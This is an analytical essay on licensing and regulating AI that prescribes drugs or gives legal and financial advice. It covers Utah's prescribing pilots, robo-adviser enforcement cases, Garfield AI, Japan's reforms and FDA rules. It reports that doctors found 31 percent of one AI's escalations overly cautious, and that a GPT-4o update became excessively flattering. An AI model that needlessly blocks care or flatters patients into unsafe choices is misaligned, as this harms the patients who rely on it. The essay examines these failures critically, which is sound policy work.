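The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the AI's approvals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 percent. The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor looked at a case only when the first had doubts, so the extra review could only raise the score. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, it still counted as a success.

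In a later phase, the two renewals that neither doctor approved would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Those two, out of 72, were not necessarily dangerous, since the doctors may only have wanted another lab result. In a status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disagreements reported so far as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although a doctor was approving every renewal at the time. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm typical users.

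Doctors also judged 31 percent of the AI's clinical escalations "overly cautious". Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the published results would then describe an older version of the product.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This counts in Doctronic's favor, because no system can match every doctor when doctors disagree. But the reviewers worked from the information the AI gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the reviewer might approve the same bad renewal as the AI.

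The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board on June 25 that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence before Utah let the AI act without a doctor's prior approval. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If Doctronic's reviewers saw the AI's answer before forming their own view, some of the 91 percent agreement may reflect this bias. A better test would hide the AI's answer from reviewers and include some cases in which renewal would be dangerous. The state has started an independent evaluation, which at least addresses the complaint that only the company was checking the AI.

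After three months, the office wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Pavelle later said that repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests that patients find the service convenient but does not show that they are healthier.

### What a 99 percent match shows

In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, Doctronic's AI produced a treatment plan that matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, or all but four. This is the company's best-known figure, and its application to Utah describes the study. Pavelle and Oskowitz were among the study's authors. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results helped persuade them that the system could renew prescriptions and also impressed Utah's commerce department.

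The study is decent evidence that the AI can suggest reasonable treatment for common urgent problems. But it did not test prescription renewals, where the danger is often that something has changed since the last visit. It also compared the AI's suggestions with clinicians' decisions, which can be wrong, rather than with patients' outcomes.

The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of the same cases. Different illnesses often get similar treatment, so it is easier to match a clinician's treatment plan than the diagnosis.

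A high match rate can also hide the most important errors. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 renewal requests are dangerous and doctors would refuse those five and no others. A program that approved everything would match the doctors 99.5 percent of the time but miss every dangerous request. Doctronic's AI does not do this, since it declined to approve 28 percent of requests. But the useful figure would be the share of dangerous requests it catches, which neither the study nor the five-month results include.

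A March analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but criticized the limited evidence available before launch, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue *new* prescriptions. Nolla Health's service diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels for it, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It may prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or is under 18, an age limit that excludes many of the people most likely to have acne.

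Utah had also let Legion Health's AI renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy among the reasons the AI must immediately send a patient to a clinician. TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That could mean three working days, which would be slow for someone becoming manic.

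| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe topical drugs |
| Review before sending | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | One physician, for the first 250 requests | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98 percent, then over 99 percent | At least 95 percent, with no missed hard stops |
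| Long-term review | 5–10 percent a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10 percent a month |

If the companies measured agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91 percent would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests, and even its 97 percent would fail Legion's. Nolla requires a lower agreement rate than Legion, but its test is probably the best designed because it also requires zero missed "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must prevent a prescription. This requirement tests directly for dangerous approvals, which a high agreement rate can hide.

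Nolla's contract is also stricter than Doctronic's original one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state's rules for such pilots require a company to report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, after which physicians must go back to reviewing every prescription.

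The risk here depends more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new or a renewal. A first prescription requires the AI to make the diagnosis itself, but a mistaken prescription for acne cream will usually irritate someone's skin, while a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed.

### After Doctronic's first year

Doctronic's twelve months ended on October 24, 2026. The company could ask the office for an extension, but as of early December, Utah does not appear to have announced a decision. Without an extension, the ban on unlicensed practice applies to the AI's renewals again, although Doctronic's doctors could still use the software and approve each renewal themselves.

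If the agreement ended in October, Doctronic had to give the state a final report within 30 days. The office also had to report to the legislature by the end of November. Those reports would be a good place to publish the number of cases, because the percentages from May are hard to interpret without it.

Utah has continued to add pilots. August AI may renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

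No other state appears to have authorized or formally rejected this kind of AI prescribing. Arizona and Texas have programs that can waive rules for AI companies, and Wyoming was preparing one in January. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) adds Delaware to the list and says similar disputes with medical boards could arise in these states.

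The board and the office have set up a joint working group. The office has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals and several options for regulating medical AI permanently. One of those options would give an AI system something like a physician's license after an FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

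## Licensing the firm or the system: robo-advisers, Garfield AI and proposals for AI clinicians

Utah's pilots suspend the ban on unlicensed practice for a limited time, and nobody holds a license for the AI. Entity licensing is a more permanent arrangement. A regulator licenses or registers the firm that provides a service, and the firm is responsible for its software. American investment regulators have treated automated advisers this way for years, and England's regulator of solicitors has authorized a law firm that provides its services through AI. Some researchers propose licensing the AI system itself.

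### Robo-advisers: the firm registers, the algorithm does not

A robo-adviser is a program that asks a customer about her finances, chooses a portfolio for her and usually manages it. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm that gives advice about securities for pay must normally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. The act does not require a human to give the advice, and the SEC has a registration category for firms that advise clients through an interactive website.

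Registration is much easier to get than a medical license. The firm files a public form about its fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, appoints a compliance officer, and lets the SEC inspect its records. The SEC does not test or approve the algorithm. The software also doesn't have to pass the exam usually required of human representatives of advisory firms.

Most of the protection comes from the firm's fiduciary duty to each client. The duty of care requires the firm to give advice in the client's best interest, and the duty of loyalty requires it to disclose its conflicts and not put its own interests first. A client can agree to a narrow service, but the firm cannot make her waive the fiduciary duty altogether. OpenAI's users, by contrast, accept terms telling them not to rely on the output as professional advice.

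In 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance on how these duties apply when an algorithm gives the advice:

1. The firm should explain how the algorithm works, what it assumes, where it could go wrong, and how far any human is involved.
2. The questionnaire should collect enough information to support suitable advice, and it should deal with inconsistent answers.
3. The firm should test the code before and after using it, and supervise any outside company that wrote it.

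Suppose a woman of 63 tells a robo-adviser that she will need her savings in two years, then chooses "maximum growth". A human adviser would ask her about the contradiction. The guidance suggests that the program should flag it, or that the firm should have a system for reviewing such answers. Medical chatbots have a similar weakness when users leave out symptoms.

Investment law also separates individualized advice from general information. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man keep publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration, because the newsletters were not tailored to any reader's portfolio. Robo-advisers tailor their advice to each client, so they can hardly use this exception.

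### Schwab's cash and Betterment's code

The SEC's largest robo-adviser case concerned loyalty to clients. Charles Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee and told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of their money to keep in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. Schwab profited because an affiliated bank lent the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

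Betterment's case was more about ordinary software faults in its automatic tax-loss harvesting, a feature that sells investments that have lost value to reduce a client's tax bill. The SEC found that between 2016 and 2019 the company had cut its scans of some accounts from every day to every other day without telling clients, and that two coding errors had stopped the feature from working properly for others. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. In April 2023 Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which went to a fund for the affected clients.

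Few people would sue over $160, and many of these clients could not have discovered the error. An agency that can inspect a firm's records is much better placed to find it. An investment adviser can also breach its fiduciary duty by failing to tell clients about an important fact, such as a change in its code, whereas the FTC's case against DoNotPay depended on what the company had claimed.

But both SEC cases relied heavily on misleading statements and came years after the conduct. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act, although they may get their fees back or have claims under state law. Financial losses are also unusually easy to measure. A firm can rerun two years of trades with the corrected code and calculate each client's loss, but nobody can work out how Scott Winters's summer would have gone with better advice.

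### Garfield AI: a law firm with an AI system

England reserves much less legal work for licensed professionals than American states do. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice without a license, so a chatbot that tells a London tenant how to recover her deposit would not usually be practicing law illegally. But Garfield AI also issues court claims for its clients, which is part of conducting litigation, and that work is reserved.

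The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield AI in 2025. The firm helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, the usual limit for a small claim in England. Winners of small claims can rarely recover their lawyers' fees from the other side, so hiring a solicitor often isn't worth the money. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, a client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system drafts documents, handles correspondence and guides the client through the claim.

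The SRA did not have to invent a new kind of license. It checked whether the firm could meet the ordinary rules for law firms, and was satisfied on several points:

- The system may not propose case law, where language models are especially likely to invent things.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.
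- The firm carries at least the minimum insurance required of every regulated law firm.

Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and they could lose their careers over it. This responsibility is the most useful part of the arrangement for a client, because she doesn't need to prove that the AI had intentions or work out whether the developer or her own prompt caused the mistake. The firm had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

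The rule on case law would have prevented one of Graciela Dela Torre's mistakes, citing a decision that does not exist. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, since people often hire a law firm because they cannot judge its work.

Garfield also says it won't advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. ChatGPT, which has no license, will discuss whether a client is likely to win. Garfield's restriction keeps the system away from difficult legal judgments, but it could leave a client paying to pursue a claim that a human solicitor would have told her to drop.

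### Garfield's record so far

Garfield's first trial was over £7,000 in unpaid fees. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used the system to write to her client, prepare the court papers and answer a counterclaim. On May 14, 2026, after a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim. Garfield's services cost her about £400, according to Lawyers Weekly's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*.

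A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case. He praised the preparation but called advocacy at trial "a fundamentally human exercise". The other side also had a barrister. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment is unpublished, so outsiders cannot see how much the AI's papers contributed. One win over an unpaid bill is modest evidence, but it shows that Garfield can take a contested claim to judgment with a barrister's help.

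The firm says clients have started more than 600 claims, and that it recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year. That is about £830 per claim started, although some were presumably unfinished. The figures do not include a success rate, the number of mistakes solicitors caught, or the number of clients who abandoned their claims. The SRA could ask for this data, and publishing it would help other regulators decide whether to copy the model.

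Most American states would struggle to license a firm like Garfield, which has outside investors, because their rules generally prevent people who are not lawyers from owning a share of a law firm. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021 and licenses firms with such owners, so it might be the easiest state to try something similar.

### Japan redraws the line

Japan has started to revise its rules for several professions at once, without creating a license for AI. Article 72 of its Attorney Act forbids non-lawyers from handling legal cases as a business for pay. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry (2026) issued a guideline on how this ban applies to AI services for businesses.

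The guideline's main test is whether a service is for disputes, meaning legal conflicts that have already surfaced or are almost inevitable. A company can generally offer AI for legal research, drafting and reviewing documents, or internal investigations if the service is not aimed at disputes, has no features specialized for them, and has safeguards against misuse. A service that drafts lawsuits or settlement agreements will generally count as legal work.

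The ministry also explains when a user's prompt counts as the company's act. Normally the user decides how to use a tool. But if a company designs a service to produce legal work automatically in response to prompts, each prompt only triggers what the company planned. A company whose design is neutral can still be responsible if it knows that a substantial share of users will probably use the service for disputes, accepts this, and takes no reasonable steps to prevent it.

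This would be a better test for Nippon Life's lawsuit than whether ChatGPT is a person. The judge would ask whether OpenAI knew that many people use ChatGPT for lawsuits and what it had done about that, and would not need to ask whether it knew about Dela Torre. However, the guideline does not cover consumers asking about their own cases, so it would not settle Dela Torre's even in Japan.

The guideline's recommended safeguards include warnings before the user types anything, a lawyer's real involvement in designing the service, and suspension of users who seriously break the terms. Under the guideline, companies should also avoid suggesting that a service replaces a lawyer's judgment.

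On October 22 Japan's government held the first meeting of a council on AI and digital reform. *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026), citing the newspaper *Yomiuri*, reports a plan to keep the bans on unlicensed legal and tax work from restricting AI services. *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the council's paper proposed using the Justice Ministry's approach as a model for other licensed professions.

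An expert panel took up the details on November 24. Its papers, as described in 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), are cautious about loosening the rules. A tax accountant who drafts a return with AI will usually be acting legally, but a company that sells the public an AI whose core purpose is to replace a tax accountant runs a high risk of breaking the law. A general-purpose AI may also break it if it in effect replaces reserved work. The papers warn that carelessly replacing professionals would endanger the interests that the licensing laws protect.

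The panel also saw draft principles for reform, one of which would have the government use AI by default once someone has confirmed that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. Users should be able to find out that AI is involved and ask for a human, and people who do not want AI should still get the services they need. The default is sensible, but the principle leaves later rules to settle the hardest questions, such as who runs the comparison and whether the AI has to match an average professional or a good one.

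*Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026) describes an interim report from early December that called for redesigning regulations while leaving final decisions and responsibility with humans. The summary does not specify which human would be responsible, whereas the SRA can name the solicitors responsible in Garfield's case. An injured client gains little from a rule that "a human is responsible" if that human could be the user, the developer or the company's president.

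According to Jiji Press' *Japan Compiles New Guidelines on AI Use in Legal Biz*, the Justice Ministry plans to set up its own panel by March 2027 and draw up new legislation in the following fiscal year. The legislation could take effect in fiscal 2028 at the earliest. Until then, Japanese companies have clearer guidance on the existing ban but few new permissions.

### Devices belong to the FDA, practice to the states

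In the United States, the FDA decides whether a medical device may be sold, and states decide who may practice medicine. A license for a medical AI system would have to account for both. The boundary is fairly clear for a scalpel, but less so for software that diagnoses a patient and chooses a drug, because that software is both a product and something close to a practitioner.

Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

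1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the reasons independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed how it applies the third condition in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated a program as a medical device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

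This helps companies that sell tools to doctors, but the exclusion does not cover a chatbot for patients, because a patient is not a health professional. A company can still argue that its general-purpose chatbot has no medical purpose, since a product's intended use depends largely on how the maker designs and describes it. That argument becomes weaker the more the company promotes the chatbot for health questions.

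Federal law also bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use legally marketed devices for her patients. A doctor may therefore follow or ignore an AI's recommendation, and her state board judges her decision, but the board has nobody to judge when there is no doctor. Because the FDA stayed out, Utah's contract with Doctronic had to cover much of what the FDA and the medical board would otherwise regulate.

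### What H.R. 238 would change

Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if it met two conditions:

- A state has authorized the AI, under a state statute, to prescribe the drug.
- The FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the AI as a device.

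Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025. He had introduced a similar one two years earlier. The House sent the 2025 bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The bill would not by itself authorize any AI system to prescribe drugs, though news coverage sometimes describes it that way. A state that objected to AI prescribing could decline to pass a law allowing it. The bill could even weaken the legal position of an AI prescriber that had only a waiver like Utah's, because it would give courts a clear federal test that the system would fail until the FDA authorized it. Separate federal rules would still apply to controlled drugs.

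The two conditions divide the work reasonably. The FDA has engineers and statisticians who can evaluate a model once for the whole country, while a state can decide which drugs an AI may prescribe and when a doctor must step in. But the bill is very short and does not say who pays when the AI makes a mistake, how closely anyone must monitor it, or what happens when its developer changes it.

### A clinical license for AI

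*The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, suggests regulating generative AI less like a device and more like a clinician. An ordinary device does one job predictably, whereas a language model can discuss almost any disease and may answer the same question differently the next day. Patel ran digital health at the FDA before joining Google. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Eric Bressman and colleagues, also asks whether it is time to license AI. Ateev Mehrotra, one of those colleagues, did research on telephone consultations that helped Teladoc in Texas.

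A license built on these ideas could borrow the main stages of a doctor's career:

| Stage | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Medical degree and exams | Exams and tests with simulated patients |
| Supervision | Residency in a hospital | Clinicians review every case, then a sample |
| Scope | A general license, limited in practice by training | A written list of conditions, patients and drugs |
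| Renewal | Continuing education | New tests after important updates, and data on patients |
| Discipline | Restriction, suspension or revocation | Loss of a task, a version or the whole license |

Utah's "digital residency" option would follow the second row. The comparison with doctors is least helpful for the third row. A dermatologist's license usually lets her treat heart disease, and the state relies on hospitals, insurers and her own caution to stop her. A company has a strong incentive to expand its AI into more kinds of medicine, so a regulator would need to write the limits into the license.

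A license of this kind would still need a legally responsible firm, because a model cannot pay a fine, buy insurance or notify patients about a recall. The sensible approach would be to license the system for certain tasks and hold a named company, and perhaps a named doctor, responsible for it. This would add a test of the software to the firm-level authorization that the SRA gave Garfield.

A state that tried this alone might face a legal challenge. Federal law prevents states from adding their own safety requirements to some medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court applied that law to block a lawsuit over a catheter that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A company with the same kind of approval could argue that a state's clinical exam is an extra safety requirement. The state would reply that it was regulating medical practice. Congress could avoid this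 dispute by giving states an explicit role, as H.R. 238 would for prescribing.

### Exams that models already pass

An entry exam in the usual format would exclude almost no AI clinicians. In 2022, Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google reported that their Flan-PaLM model scored 67.6 percent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where about 60 percent is a pass. The next year, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 percent.

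These exams work reasonably well for people because a student who can answer the questions has also spent years with patients. A model may have the knowledge without the skills that come from that experience. In the Oxford trial, people who used chatbots did no better than the control group. A useful exam would include patients who forget to mention a symptom, insist that they are fine, or want a drug they should not have. It would also need to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers.

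The number of test cases matters too, as it did for Doctronic's first 250 renewals. After *n* independent cases without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Medical students don't have to be tested on this many cases, but an AI system might see a million patients, far more than any of them will.

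### Which version has the license?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too flattering. The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests. A similar update might barely change a model's medical exam score but make it much more likely to agree with a patient who wants to stay home.

A license that covered "GPT-4o" would have covered the model before, during and after that mistake. The safest rule would license one exact version and require a new application for any change, but it would also delay fixes. A company that discovered its system was missing signs of stroke should not have to wait six months to correct it.

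The FDA already partly addresses this problem for devices by letting a company get advance approval for a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. The company can then make those changes without a new application. A clinical license could work similarly, allowing small corrections under the plan but requiring a full retest for a new model or a new type of patient. If a retest used 3,000 cases and a doctor spent ten minutes grading each one, the grading would take 500 hours. A large AI company could easily pay for that at each major release, though probably not for weekly changes.

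Someone would still have to detect unannounced changes. A regulator could send the same test cases every week through ordinary accounts, much as Pennsylvania's investigator did with "Emilie". If the answers changed a lot, the company would have to explain why.

### One license and a million patients

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 230 days a year, has 4,600 visits a year. At a rate of one dangerous error per 10,000 visits, she will make one about every two years, and a licensing board may never hear of her. An AI with the same error rate and a million consultations a year will make about 100 dangerous errors a year.

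A board that counted injuries would revoke the AI's license almost immediately, even though the 217 doctors needed for the same work would also make about 100 dangerous errors in total. The board should therefore compare error rates, but it should also consider how the errors are distributed. The doctors' mistakes would have many causes, while a model might make the same mistake with every patient who takes a particular combination of drugs. That fault could injure dozens of people in a week and might not show up in a yearly average.

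When a board suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually take over her patients. But if the board switched off an AI that renewed prescriptions for a million people, some of them would run out of blood pressure tablets before they could see a clinician, and could be harmed as a result.

A regulator would therefore need steps short of suspension, such as removing one drug from the list or making the company return to an earlier version. It could also require doctors to review every case again, as Utah's rules do after a severe injury. The company should have to arrange emergency supplies and human cover before it gets the license, because a company with enough patients would otherwise become very hard to suspend.

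### Systems that never apply

OpenAI could avoid all of these tests by never applying for a license, and ChatGPT already answers health questions for an enormous number of people. If the state does not enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against general chatbots, clinical licensing mainly adds costs for the companies careful enough to apply. Patients might then get their advice from a cheaper, untested system.

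A license would be worth having if it let a company do something that unlicensed companies cannot. Prescribing is the obvious example, because a pharmacist can refuse an order from a system without authority to prescribe. Insurers could also cover only consultations with a licensed AI, and hospitals could connect only licensed systems to their records.

None of these gatekeepers prevents a user from getting written advice. A woman whose licensed AI refuses to raise her dose can immediately ask ChatGPT the same question, and if she already has the tablets, she can follow its answer without going through a pharmacist.
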